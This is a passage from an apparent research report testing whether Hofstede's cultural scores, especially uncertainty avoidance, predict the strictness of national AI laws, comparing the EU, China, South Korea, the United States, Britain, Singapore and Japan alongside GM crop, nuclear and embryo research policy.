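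The table ranks the seven jurisdictions by how strictly they regulate AI. It counts only binding rules that specifically target AI or automated decisions and that applied in early December 2026. A jurisdiction ranks higher if its rules ban or delay more uses, impose requirements on more kinds of AI and carry heavier penalties. American state laws count for less than national ones because each applies in only one state.

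| Rank | Jurisdiction | UAI | Main rules | Who must obey | Heaviest penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU | 73 (members' average) | AI Act | suppliers and professional users of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover | in stages since February 2025 |
| 2 | China | 30 | rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels | companies offering these services to the public | suspension; for grave data offences, 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover | 2022 to 2025 |
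| 3 | South Korea | 85 | AI Framework Act | companies that develop or offer AI | 30 million won | January 2026 |
| 4 | United States | 46 | no general federal act; state laws such as California's on the largest models | developers of those models | $1 million per violation in California | January 2026 |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 35 | data law on automated decisions | organisations making important decisions about people without human involvement | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | 2018, relaxed by a 2025 act |
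| 6 | Singapore | 8 | ban on realistic fakes of election candidates | publishers and online platforms | S$1 million for platforms | passed in 2024 |
| 7 | Japan | 92 | AI promotion act | companies, which must cooperate with government policy | none | September 2025 |

The EU's UAI is the average of its members' scores, excluding Cyprus, which has none. Some of the ranks are debatable. China could rank first because companies there must pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The EU ranks first here because its bans cover public bodies and private companies in all sectors, and its fines are larger.

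Ranking the seven by UAI as well gives a correlation (*r*) of −0.04 between the two sets of ranks. Putting China above the EU changes it to −0.14, and moving Japan above Britain and Singapore changes it to 0.32. With so few cases, only a correlation stronger than about 0.78 would be statistically significant.

The correlation is near zero because of China and Japan. Among the other five countries it is 0.9, but this is weak evidence for the cultural explanation, because dropping cases that contradict a theory will always make the theory look better supported. There is a principled reason to leave out China, where the public has little say over the law and public unease may not lead to regulation. But removing China alone raises the correlation only to 0.09.

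### Why Japan is lenient and China strict

Japan has the highest UAI of the seven and the weakest law. Its 2025 act sets up a government AI headquarters and calls for a national plan. Officials can investigate harmful cases but can respond only with guidance and advice. Companies and the public had been slow to take up AI, and the government wanted them to use it more.

A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that Japanese officials have long steered companies through informal guidance, which companies usually follow. Hofstede's theory covers unwritten as well as written rules, so this guidance might satisfy Japan's need for order without fines. This explanation may well describe how Japanese regulation works, but it also makes the theory very hard to test, because both a strict law and no law would fit it. South Korea, which scores only seven points lower on the index, chose a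 binding act.

China presents the opposite problem because it has a low UAI but many binding rules. Those on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on deepfakes in January 2023, generative AI in August 2023 and labels for AI-made content in September 2025.

Political control explains the content of these rules better than unease about technology. The 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt. This exemption fits a government concerned about what citizens read and see better than one worried mainly about the unknown dangers of AI, which would have had less reason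 to exempt research.

McIlvaney (2025), in *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy*, writes that the Chinese government wants both to restrict technologies that could disturb social order and to fund AI so that it can compete with the West. The 2023 rules reflect both aims. The final version was noticeably milder than the draft published three months earlier, which would also have applied to research.

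### General AI laws and separate rules

Countries' AI laws also differ in form. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, separates jurisdictions that apply one set of AI rules across all sectors from those that adapt existing rules to particular uses. Hofstede's theory arguably fits this distinction better than strictness, because a general law lets everyone know in advance what to expect. The table adds UAI scores to Park's classification.

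| Approach | Jurisdictions and UAI scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| General AI law, passed or in preparation | Peru 87, Chile 86, South Korea 85, Mexico 82, Colombia 80, Brazil 76, EU 73, Vietnam 30 | 75 |
| Separate rules for particular uses | Japan 92, Israel 81, Switzerland 58, United States 46, India 40, United Kingdom 35, China 30, Singapore 8 | 49 |

In this new calculation, the correlation between the UAI and choosing a general law is 0.51. A correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty, which makes this the AI law result that most favours the cultural explanation.

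The correlation depends heavily on Latin America. Five of the eight jurisdictions in the first row are Latin American, and they share legal traditions, have similar UAI scores and follow one another's bills. Four of the five had not finished passing their laws when Park wrote. If the five count as a single case with their average score, the correlation falls to 0.34 and is no longer significant.

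Park also describes the countries in the second row as leaders in AI development, which suggests a different explanation. A country with AI companies to protect may prefer to avoid a general law, while one that mostly buys AI from abroad has less to lose from one. The two explanations predict different outcomes for Japan, Israel and Vietnam, and the industry explanation fits all three. Japan and Israel have high UAI scores and substantial AI industries, and both avoided a general law. Vietnam has a low score and a small industry, and its general law took effect in March 2026.

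South Korea is an exception because it has strong AI companies of its own but still passed a general AI law. Park attributes this to the country's ministries and campaigners.

### Statistical models of AI policy

Nobody appears to have published a cross-country model that relates uncertainty scores to the strictness of AI law. The closest recent work, an undergraduate thesis by McIlvaney, compared an index of electoral democracy with the number of AI policies listed for each of 69 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's (OECD) database. The database sorts policies into governance, guidance and regulation, financial support, and other incentives.

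None of the relationships was statistically significant. More democratic countries tended to have fewer guidance and regulation policies, but McIlvaney treats this as purely exploratory. The number of policies is also a poor measure of strictness, because a voluntary guideline counts as much as a ban. The thesis cites earlier work with opposing conclusions. One study found that authoritarian countries tend to place fewer regulatory barriers on AI, and another argued that China and Russia want to control AI through regulation and use it to keep their rulers in power.

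### Germany and the United States

Eitle and Buxmann (2020), in *Cultural Differences in Machine Learning Adoption*, come closest to using uncertainty avoidance to explain AI regulation. They compared how companies in Germany (UAI 65) and the United States (46) adopt machine learning, and concluded that the low American score "is reflected in the absence of data protection regulations".

The full paper, which Eitle (2023) reprinted in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in an Organizational Context*, describes 21 telephone interviews from the summer of 2019. Ten participants worked in Germany and 11 in the United States, nearly all in senior technical posts. Six Germans but only one American said that machine learning projects need a lot of preparation, such as cleaning up old databases. Three Germans mentioned strong privacy rules, and seven Americans mentioned weak ones. German participants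 were also warier of storing data in the cloud, and one described a formal risk assessment done before any transfer.

These interviews are good evidence of how companies behave under different laws but poor evidence of why the laws differ, because the participants ran data science teams and had no part in writing the laws. German companies may prepare their data carefully because they can be penalized under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if they don't. In that case, the law would be the cause of their caution rather than a result of it.

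The GDPR is hard to attribute to German culture. It applies equally in Denmark (uncertainty score 23) and Sweden (29), and Sweden passed the world's first national data protection law in 1973. One participant pointed out that California already had a similar law, and about 20 US states have since passed general privacy laws while the US score has not changed.

Eitle and Buxmann also use Hofstede's scores for *power distance*, the acceptance of unequal power, to explain why American executives were much more involved in choosing projects. The two countries are only five points apart on that measure. They are 24 points apart on individualism, a larger gap than the one in uncertainty avoidance, but Eitle and Buxmann found no effect of it. If a five-point gap can matter more than a 24-point one, the scores do not predict much in advance.

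A comparison of two countries cannot separate one possible cause from the others. Any two measures on which the countries differ have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. Germany and the United States also differ in EU membership, legal tradition, the size of their technology companies and memories of state surveillance, and each of these "predicts" data protection law as well as the UAI does. Two cases can still suggest how a cause might work, or refute a claim that is supposed to hold without exception.

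Eitle and Buxmann (2020) acknowledge that their findings from two Western countries may not apply elsewhere, and they call for a larger quantitative test. The follow-up, *Uncovering Cultural Differences in Organizational Readiness for Artificial Intelligence* (Zöll, Eitle and Hendriks, 2024), uses statistical methods but compares the same two countries. Wilczek and colleagues, who surveyed attitudes to AI regulation in ten countries, cite the 2020 paper to support the claim that national culture can shape people's preferences about regulation, but the interviews in that paper did not measure those preferences.

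### One law for Denmark and Portugal

The AI Act applies the same rules to Denmark (uncertainty score 23) and Portugal (104), so the EU's 27 members count as one test of the cultural explanation rather than 27. Their votes don't provide more tests, because all 27 governments endorsed the final text in February 2024.

National attitudes could still affect how members enforce the Act, because each country creates its own supervisory bodies and sets penalties within EU limits. The evidence so far is mixed. Denmark was the first member to pass a law naming its authorities, in May 2025. Italy (75) went further than the Act required, with a national AI law that took effect in October 2025, and Spain (86) has been preparing one.

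The EU's legal powers help to explain why it has a single AI law. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones so that the single market works. The 2026 amendment has the same legal basis. Once several members were considering their own AI rules, the European Commission had a reason to propose a single law, regardless of how anxious Europeans were.

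Much of the AI Act's design also came from earlier EU laws. For decades, manufacturers of machines, toys and medical devices have had to show that their products meet safety standards before selling them. The Act extends this method to software, and one way AI can be classed as high-risk is by being part of a product that already needs an outside safety check. The Act also follows the GDPR in regulating foreign companies and setting fines as a share of their turnover.

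Legal power alone is not enough, since the US Congress can also regulate a continental market and has not passed a general AI act. Sweden and Denmark have strict traditions of consumer protection but low UAI scores, which makes it difficult to argue from the UAI that Europeans built this body of product and data law because they dislike uncertainty.

### Lobbying over the AI Act

Companies influenced the Act both during negotiations and after it passed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for *foundation models*, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were then the best-known European developers of such models, and both had argued against strict rules.

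The three countries' UAI scores are 86, 65 and 75, so the members most tolerant of uncertainty did not lead the resistance. The final Act kept binding duties for these models but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful ones. It also lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, signed a letter asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay. The letter may not have caused the delay, because the technical standards companies needed were also late and the American government was pressing the EU to relax its rules. Still, the companies had organised to ask for roughly what they later received.

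Digital rights groups campaigning for stricter rules also got part of what they wanted. They had pressed for bans on biometric surveillance, and the European Parliament supported them. The Act partially bans live facial recognition by the police, a compromise with governments that wanted wider exceptions.

### How the EU's approach reached South Korea

South Korea had no single market to protect, but it modelled a milder law on the EU's. Park attributes this choice mainly to the science ministry's interests. The ministry's AI division came from a former telecommunications regulator that had already extended its authority from phone networks to internet services and platforms. A law covering all sectors gave the ministry authority over AI that other ministries might otherwise have claimed.

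Campaigners also influenced the law. The ministry wanted it to state that companies could launch products first and face regulation later. Civil society groups attacked this principle, the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it in 2023, and the bill lapsed when that parliament ended in 2024. The next parliament removed the principle and passed the law in December 2024, but without the EU-style bans that progressive lawmakers and campaigners also wanted.

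Industry pushed for a milder Korean law. Naver, a Korean company, had about 63% of the domestic search market in 2025, compared with Google's 30%, and Park argues that the survival of such companies was critical in keeping the law milder than the EU's. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft, OpenAI and other American firms, sent the government recommendations in 2021 and 2025. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports more than 70 rounds of consultation on the detailed rules.

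Part of Park's account supports the cultural explanation. Korean media and voters tend to blame the government when an accident happens and there was no law to punish those responsible, which put pressure on the ministry to legislate quickly. Hofstede would expect a similar demand for rules in a country with a UAI of 85, although Park does not use Hofstede's scores. Park describes the ministry's motives as a critic, having advised it against the EU's approach in 2021 and later helped draft proposals for changing the Act.

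When countries copy each other's AI laws, they become less independent as tests of culture's influence. Korean legislators took the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill, which expired in January 2025 when Canada's parliament was suspended. Park groups Vietnam and several Latin American countries with the EU, and warns others following its example about the Korean law's mistakes. Culture might still influence which model a country borrows, but testing that would require data on the models it considered and rejected.

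### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The strictness of AI laws has changed considerably since the start of 2025, but the UAI scores have not. The EU's changes are the best documented. The table compares the original start dates for the EU's high-risk duties with the new dates under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
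| Built into products that EU safety law covers | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Park also points to the political influence of a 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, and of American criticism of EU regulation at a Paris summit in February 2025. The amendment also softened companies' duty to train staff. They originally had to ensure that employees understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

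The postponement brings EU rules closer to other countries', as the cultural explanation predicts once a technology becomes familiar. But the EU justified it by the difficulty of applying the law, and did not claim that high-risk systems had turned out safer than legislators feared. One could argue that people who dislike ambiguity would rather wait for clear standards than obey vague rules. That argument would make both the original deadline and its postponement evidence of the same attitude.

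South Korea changed its approach through detailed rules, without rewriting the Act. According to Park, the ministry interpreted the law so that many organisations that use AI count as "users" whom developers must protect, rather than as operators with duties of their own. A company that screens job applicants with AI, for example, can be the protected user, while the rejected applicant receives much less protection. Park considers this a mistake, and a presidential council has told the ministry to work on amendments.

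In the United States, the changes followed an election. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. His allies in Congress then tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 he asked Congress to legislate on six subjects, including child protection and innovation.

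The states, meanwhile, had been regulating AI. Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024, though it later postponed the start from February to June 2026, and California's law on the largest models took effect in January 2026. The same American score of 46 applies to the president who wanted states to stop regulating, the states that continued, and the senators who protected their right to do so. Federalism and party control explain these differences more directly than the score does.

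Britain has been more consistent. In 2023, a Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying its own rules. After it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but no such law was in force by late 2026. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed more automated decisions, as long as people can challenge the result and ask for human review. Britain's UAI of 35 fits this light regulation, but it cannot explain why Labour promised a law and then held back.

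The United States, Britain and the EU all tightened their rules on sexual deepfakes during the same period. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Britain's 2025 act made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems intended to produce such images or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The three have UAI scores of 46, 35 and 73 respectively, but they responded similarly to a harm that was already visible and well understood.

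## Long-term orientation and government readiness for AI

National AI laws changed quickly in 2025 and 2026, but a country's capacity to use AI changes more slowly because it depends on engineers, networks and public administration. A stable cultural score is therefore more likely to predict this capacity than to predict AI laws. Hofstede's long-term orientation predicts capacity better than the UAI does, but capacity is a poor predictor of how strictly a country regulates AI.

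### What long-term orientation measures

For the original Chinese Values Survey, Michael Harris Bond's team questioned 50 male and 50 female students in each of 23 countries. One cluster of answers had no equivalent among the dimensions Hofstede had found in his IBM data. Bond called it "Confucian Work Dynamism", but Hofstede renamed it long-term orientation, partly because respondents in at most six of the countries had heard of Confucius.

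Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, tried to reproduce long-term orientation with ten World Values Survey questions. They used answers from 38 countries and provinces, mostly from 1998 and 1999. The table shows the main values at each end of the scale.

| Survey | Long-term orientation | Short-term orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Values Survey | perseverance, thrift, ordering relationships by status, a sense of shame | personal steadiness, protecting one's "face", respect for tradition, returning greetings, favours and gifts |
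| World Values Survey | teaching children thrift and perseverance | service to others, national pride, religious faith, making one's parents proud, parents putting their children first |

None of these values concerns technology or government, and only thrift and perseverance have an obvious connection with the future.

The old and new scores correlate at 0.81, but only 13 countries had both, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.9. Some countries' scores changed greatly. Germany's rose from 31 in the older edition, according to the consultancy Culture Matters, to 83 in the newer one, according to a country profile on the Danish school platform Lectio. A researcher could therefore attribute the same German policy to short-term or long-term thinking, depending on the edition.

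Minkov and Bond, who both helped develop the long-term orientation score, have since proposed replacing it. In *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018), they and their colleagues conclude that it lacks theoretical coherence. Their alternative, *flexibility versus monumentalism*, uses data from 54 countries. Minkov's earlier work describes this as a contrast between humble, adaptable people and proud people with a fixed sense of who they are.

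### GLOBE's future orientation is a different measure

GLOBE asked managers directly about planning. As with uncertainty avoidance, societies with higher practices scores tend to have lower values scores. *Changing Cultures in the Mirror of GLOBE Research* (Bakacsi, 2014) reports a correlation of −0.41 between the two future orientation scores across 61 societies. Managers in the Nordic countries reported more planning than average and wanted the least of any region, while managers in sub-Saharan Africa wanted the most.

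Hofstede's comparison of the two projects reports correlations between long-term orientation and groups of GLOBE scores that rise and fall together, but no direct correlation with GLOBE's future orientation. Across 30 countries, the only significant correlation was −0.58, with a group made up of managers' wishes for closer families and for higher performance. GLOBE's future orientation scores belonged to a different group, which closely follows national income.

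The measures can diverge widely, as they do in Eastern Europe. Managers there reported the least planning of GLOBE's ten regions, with an average of 3.37 out of 7. But Minkov and Hofstede found that eastern parts of the region scored high on long-term orientation, with Albania at 71 and Moldova at 64 on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Looking into the future* (Venaik, Zhu and Brewer, 2013) concludes that Hofstede's long-term orientation score and GLOBE's two scores are not interchangeable. According to the paper, Hofstede's score contrasts tradition with thrift, GLOBE's practices score contrasts living in the present with planning, and GLOBE's values score measures how much planning people would like. The choice of measure can alter research results. *Temporal orientation as a robust predictor of innovation* (Barreto, Lanivich and Cox, 2022) found that Hofstede's and GLOBE's measures had different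 effects on national innovation.

### Planning ahead could mean safeguards or investment

Neither long-term orientation nor government readiness for AI clearly predicts strict regulation. A government that plans decades ahead might restrict AI early, before companies and public services depend on it. It might equally spend early on computing centres and training so that the country does not fall behind. Long-term thinking could also favour or oppose nuclear power, because reactors can supply electricity for decades but their waste stays dangerous for far longer.

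Countries with very high long-term orientation scores can have either binding AI rules or a law without penalties. *Culture and Business* gives scores of 100 for South Korea, 88 for Japan and 87 for China, compared with 72 for Singapore and 26 for the United States. South Korea and China have binding rules, while Japan's AI act has no penalties. In a new calculation, the five countries' scores have a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the strictness of their AI laws, though five countries are too few to establish a relationship.

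None of the studies of GM crops, nuclear power or embryo research discussed here reports testing whether long-term orientation predicts policy. Any claim that long-term thinking explains those laws therefore lacks the kind of evidence that researchers have begun to collect for uncertainty avoidance.

### AI readiness in 61 countries

In the broadest test, *The association between national culture and AI readiness*, Komatsu, Ždanovič and colleagues (2026) compared Hofstede's six national culture scores with the Government AI Readiness Index 2024, which the consultancy Oxford Insights publishes to measure how well prepared governments are to use AI. The study covered the 61 countries with complete data, and their readiness scores ranged from 29 to 87 out of 100.

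The table shows their correlations. It also converts their regression coefficients into the difference in readiness associated with scoring 20 points higher on one cultural dimension when the other five scores stay the same. *Indulgence* is Hofstede's score for how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves.

| Hofstede score | Correlation with readiness | Share of variation | Change in readiness for 20 more points |
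|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.55 | 30% | +4.5 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.47 | 22% | +5.4 |
| Power distance | −0.38 | 14% | +0.1, not significant |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.31 | 10% | −2.0, not significant |
| Masculinity | −0.10 | 1% | −1.6, not significant |
| Indulgence | −0.01 | 0% | +2.0, not significant |

Four of the six scores correlate significantly with readiness when tested one at a time. When all six are in the same model, only individualism and long-term orientation remain significant, although uncertainty avoidance narrowly misses the threshold (p = 0.061). Power distance no longer has any effect, probably because countries that accept unequal power also tend to score low on individualism. Together, the six scores account for 55% of the variation in readiness, or about 50% after the standard correction for the number of variables.

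Komatsu and colleagues did not control for national income, which they leave to future research along with digital infrastructure and education. This is a serious gap because rich countries can more easily afford fast networks, universities and well-staffed ministries. Hofstede found that national wealth correlated strongly with individualism and power distance, and weakly with uncertainty avoidance.

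Even a weak link between wealth and uncertainty avoidance could explain most of the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and readiness. As an illustration, suppose income correlated at 0.8 with readiness and at −0.3 with the UAI. Income alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × −0.3, or −0.24, between the UAI and readiness. The observed correlation is −0.31, so a cultural effect might add little.

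Income is less likely to explain the result on long-term orientation. Minkov and Hofstede found a correlation of only 0.08 between long-term orientation and income per head. But their sample included few rich countries, with only Spain and Sweden from Western Europe, so the link could be stronger among the 61 countries in the readiness study.

Schooling and economic growth are other possible explanations. Minkov and Hofstede's long-term orientation scores correlated at 0.58 with pupils' results in a 2003 mathematics test across 18 countries, and at 0.59 with economic growth from 1970 to 2007 across 29 countries. A country with good mathematics teaching and a fast-growing economy will probably have more engineers and technology companies, whether or not its government plans far ahead.

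The highest-scoring countries reached similar levels of readiness with very different cultural scores. The United States ranked first with 87.03 and Singapore second with 84.25. The United States scores 71 points higher on individualism, which corresponds to about 16 points of readiness in the model, while Singapore scores 46 points higher on long-term orientation, which corresponds to about 12. Japan ranked 12th with a UAI of 92, so high uncertainty avoidance does not prevent a country from preparing well.

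### Why readiness is not strictness

The readiness index measures how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. It combines 40 indicators in three groups, covering government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The indicators include whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth over a billion dollars it has, and how much it spends on research. None of these three depends on how many uses of AI a country bans.

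Some regulation raises a country's readiness score. A data protection law does, for example, because officials need clear rules for handling personal data before they can use AI on it. A country can therefore score well with either strict or light regulation. The United States, Singapore and Japan all score well, but their AI laws were among the four least strict of the seven compared earlier.

The negative correlation with uncertainty avoidance therefore does not show that public unease leads to strict laws. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people who dislike ambiguity adopt new technology more slowly when its safety and regulation seem inadequate. If so, officials could keep AI out of a tax office because they prefer the procedures they know, even if no law forbids it.

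### Combinations of cultural traits

In a 2025 study, James Denford, Gregory Dawson and Kevin Desouza used a different method, *qualitative comparative analysis*, to compare culture, AI readiness and national AI strategies in 33 countries. This method looks for combinations of traits that tend to go with an outcome, instead of estimating a separate effect for each trait. The Queensland University of Technology summarizes the study in *The hidden driver of AI success*.

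Half of Hofstede's cultural dimensions mattered only in combination with others, and several different combinations were associated with high readiness. This is consistent with the contrast between the United States and Singapore. Low uncertainty avoidance was associated with better research results. Italy, which has high uncertainty avoidance and low indulgence, had poor research results.

Small samples are a problem for this method. If each of Hofstede's six scores can be high or low, there are 64 possible combinations. With 33 countries, at least 31 combinations have no example, and many others may have only one. Italy's research results could then reflect its universities or public finances as easily as its mix of traits.

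The most relevant finding for regulation is that culture was closely tied to readiness but only loosely to strategy. Governments use AI strategies to set out what they intend to do, including about regulation, so strategies reflect political choices more directly than readiness does. According to the summary, governments often imitate one another's strategies, follow political cycles or measure themselves against global leaders. Strategies are not legally binding, so this is only indirect evidence about law, but it suggests that culture has less influence on what governments plan than on what their countries can already do.

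### Cybersecurity commitments in 74 countries

Alexander Kharlamov and Ganna Pogrebna of the University of Birmingham come closer to predicting regulation from culture. Security Magazine's *Do Cultural Differences Account for Global Gap in Online Regulation?* (2019) reports that they used measures of cultural values in 74 countries to predict scores on the Global Cybersecurity Index, which the UN's International Telecommunication Union produces.

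They placed countries on a scale from "competitive" to "co-operative" values. They argue that people in competitive cultures take more risks online, for example by using insecure Wi-Fi or going without antivirus software, and that governments respond with heavier regulation. This is almost the reverse of the uncertainty avoidance account, which attributes the demand for rules to public unease rather than reckless behaviour.

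They found more risk-taking and stricter rules in China, their main example, than in the United States, and stricter rules in the United States than in Britain. UAI scores do not follow that order, because the United States scores highest of the three.

The Global Cybersecurity Index is also a doubtful measure of strictness. It covers law, technical measures, organisation, training and co-operation, so most of it concerns a country's ability to defend its networks. A high score does not mean that a country restricts what people do online. In the 2018 edition, Britain ranked first and the United States second, both ahead of China, which contradicts the order of the three countries in the example.

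### AI patents after the EU's data protection law

Culture may also change a regulation's effects. In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) studied AI patents before and after the EU announced the GDPR. They compared the change in countries that the law affected with the change in other countries. For instance, if patents had grown by 10% in the affected countries and 30% elsewhere, this method would attribute the 20-point gap to the law.

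Yoon and colleagues found that countries affected by the GDPR produced fewer AI patents than they otherwise would have. The loss was larger where uncertainty avoidance, power distance and long-term orientation were high, and smaller where individualism, masculinity and indulgence were high. They argue that culture shapes how inventors expect the law's paperwork and limits on data to affect their work. Some earlier studies found that firms responded to the GDPR by spending more on research and filing more patents, while others found less venture capital for technology firms and a shift from radical to incremental innovation.

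The comparison depends on the assumption that AI patents would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the law. Some of the six cultural results may also overlap. Yoon and colleagues cite work by Beugelsdijk and Welzel suggesting that individualism and power distance are opposite ends of one dimension, and that indulgence and long-term orientation are opposite ends of another. If that is right, the findings that indulgence reduces the loss and that long-term orientation increases it are largely the same result.

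One study links long-term orientation to higher AI readiness, and the other links it to a larger fall in AI patents. Both could be true if inventors in long-term-oriented countries invest heavily in AI but invest less when they expect a law to limit their future access to data. A label such as "favourable to AI" would not describe such a country well.

The study takes the GDPR as given, so it cannot explain why the EU adopted it. Culture is in the analysis only as a possible reason the law's effects differed between countries. If those differences are real, governments in countries with high uncertainty avoidance would have an economic reason to want looser data rules, because strict rules would reduce AI innovation more there.

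## Culture against institutions and interest groups across the four technologies

If dislike of uncertainty makes countries regulate strictly, the same countries should be strict about GM crops, nuclear reactors, embryo research and AI. The table compares six countries' policies. "Strict" means a country forbids or heavily burdens the technology compared with the other countries, so the labels are rough.

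| Country | UAI | GM crops, 2008 | Nuclear power, 2026 | Research on spare embryos | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 23 | strict | strict: no reactors | lenient: legal for some medical purposes | strict: EU AI Act |
| United Kingdom | 35 | strict | lenient: building reactors | lenient: legal with a licence | lenient: no general law |
| United States | 46 | lenient | lenient: allows new reactors | lenient: no federal ban | lenient: no general federal law |
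| Germany | 65 | strict | strict: closed its last reactors | strict: a crime | strict: EU AI Act |
| France | 86 | strict | lenient: plans six more reactors | lenient: legal with permission | strict: EU AI Act |
| Japan | 92 | strict | lenient: restarting reactors | lenient: legal under guidelines | lenient: no penalties |

Germany is strict on all four technologies, Denmark on three, France on two, Britain and Japan on one each, and the United States on none. A new calculation gives a correlation of −0.04 between the number of strict policies and the UAI. Six countries are too few to establish a correlation, but the table allows a logical test that does not depend on sample size.

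### Why one score cannot fit every technology

In its simplest form, the cultural explanation amounts to this equation:

strictness = usual strictness for that technology + (effect × UAI) + everything else

If UAI has the same effect on the regulation of every technology, the country with the higher score should always be the stricter of any two, unless other factors intervene. Japan and the United States, neither of which is bound by EU law, do not fit this pattern. Japan's UAI is 46 points higher, and its GM rules scored 0.70 on the strictness index, compared with 0.35 for the American rules. But on AI, Japan ranked last of seven jurisdictions for strictness and the United States ranked fourth. A constant effect of UAI, whether positive or negative, cannot by itself produce both results.

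A score that never varies within a country can at most explain why that country is stricter than others on average. Only something that differs between technologies can explain why France restricts GM maize but builds reactors.

The EU's powers may help explain why the pattern differs by technology. EU law covers GM crops and AI but leaves reactors and embryo research to member countries. Denmark, Germany and France have the same labels as each other for GM crops and AI, but different ones for reactors and embryo research. Interest groups also vary by technology. American farmers export GM maize, Germany's churches opposed embryo research, and Japan has AI companies to protect.

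But some institutional explanations have the same weakness as the UAI. Kitschelt's measure of how open a state is to protest is also a fixed national feature, so it cannot alone explain why one state treats two technologies differently. And if a researcher can choose a different lobby or court to explain each of the table's 24 entries, the explanation cannot be proved wrong.

Jasanoff finds that governments have durable national styles of regulation across issues, such as the American reliance on measurements and lawsuits. A government could apply the same style to crops and reactors and still ban one and license the other. Culture could therefore still explain how governments decide, but the original claim was about how strict they are.

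### Whether culture acts only on unfamiliar technologies

A defender of the UAI could reply that the effect varies by technology, because people who dislike uncertainty may object only to what seems unfamiliar. The French, for example, might see a nuclear reactor as an ordinary power station but a field of GM maize as strange.

Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate many hazards on several scales. Weber and Ancker (2010) review such studies in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*. The ratings mostly reduce to two factors. *Dread* is high when a hazard could kill many people suddenly. *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard is new, when people cannot detect it, or when its effects come late. The same two factors appeared in countries as different as France, Japan, Hungary and the Soviet Union.

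Japanese students regarded nuclear hazards as old and well known, while American students did not. The researchers attributed this difference to the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945. If familiarity removes the effect of uncertainty avoidance, it could explain why Japan runs reactors despite scoring 92 on the Uncertainty Avoidance Index (UAI).

Americans rated high-tech hazards and those with high unknown risk as the most serious, while Hungarians were more concerned about everyday hazards such as driving. The theory would predict the reverse, because Hungary's UAI score is 82 and the American score is 46.

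To test the theory properly, researchers would measure unfamiliarity before anyone looked at the laws. They could ask people in 30 countries how new, undetectable and poorly understood they find each of 20 technologies, and a separate team would score the laws. If the theory is right, a country's UAI score will make little difference to its rules on familiar technologies and more difference the less familiar the technology is.

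The ratings would have to come from before the law, or from people in other countries, because a ban keeps a technology unfamiliar. Germans, for example, might find GM crops strange because hardly any German farmer has grown them.

Nobody appears to have run this test. The existing evidence tends to weigh against the theory. AI is the newest of the four technologies, yet the UAI had no clear relationship with the strictness of AI law in seven jurisdictions. Japan was also early to relax its rules on gene-edited plants.

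Research on financial risk by Weber and Christopher Hsee provides a successful explanation of this kind. Chinese participants in their experiments took more financial risks than Americans, and Weber and Hsee proposed that Chinese people could expect relatives and friends to help if they lost money. The researchers therefore predicted that the difference would disappear where relatives could not share the loss, as with a bad grade or a medicine that does not work. As predicted, Chinese participants took no more risks than Americans with term papers or painkillers. They also had larger social networks, and nationality no longer predicted risk-taking once the researchers controlled for network size. Unlike this explanation, the unfamiliarity reply does not yet predict where cultural differences in regulation should appear and where they should not.

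### A hundred risks in Europe and the United States

GM crops, nuclear reactors, embryo research and AI are all famous controversies, so they are less representative than the 100 risks that Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues compared in Europe and the United States. Those risks were drawn at random from published studies and ranged from crime and alcohol to toxic substances and accidents at work.

Two researchers independently judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004, then settled their disagreements. They scored a risk +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. For Europe, they looked for EU law and the strictest national rules they could find.

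| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

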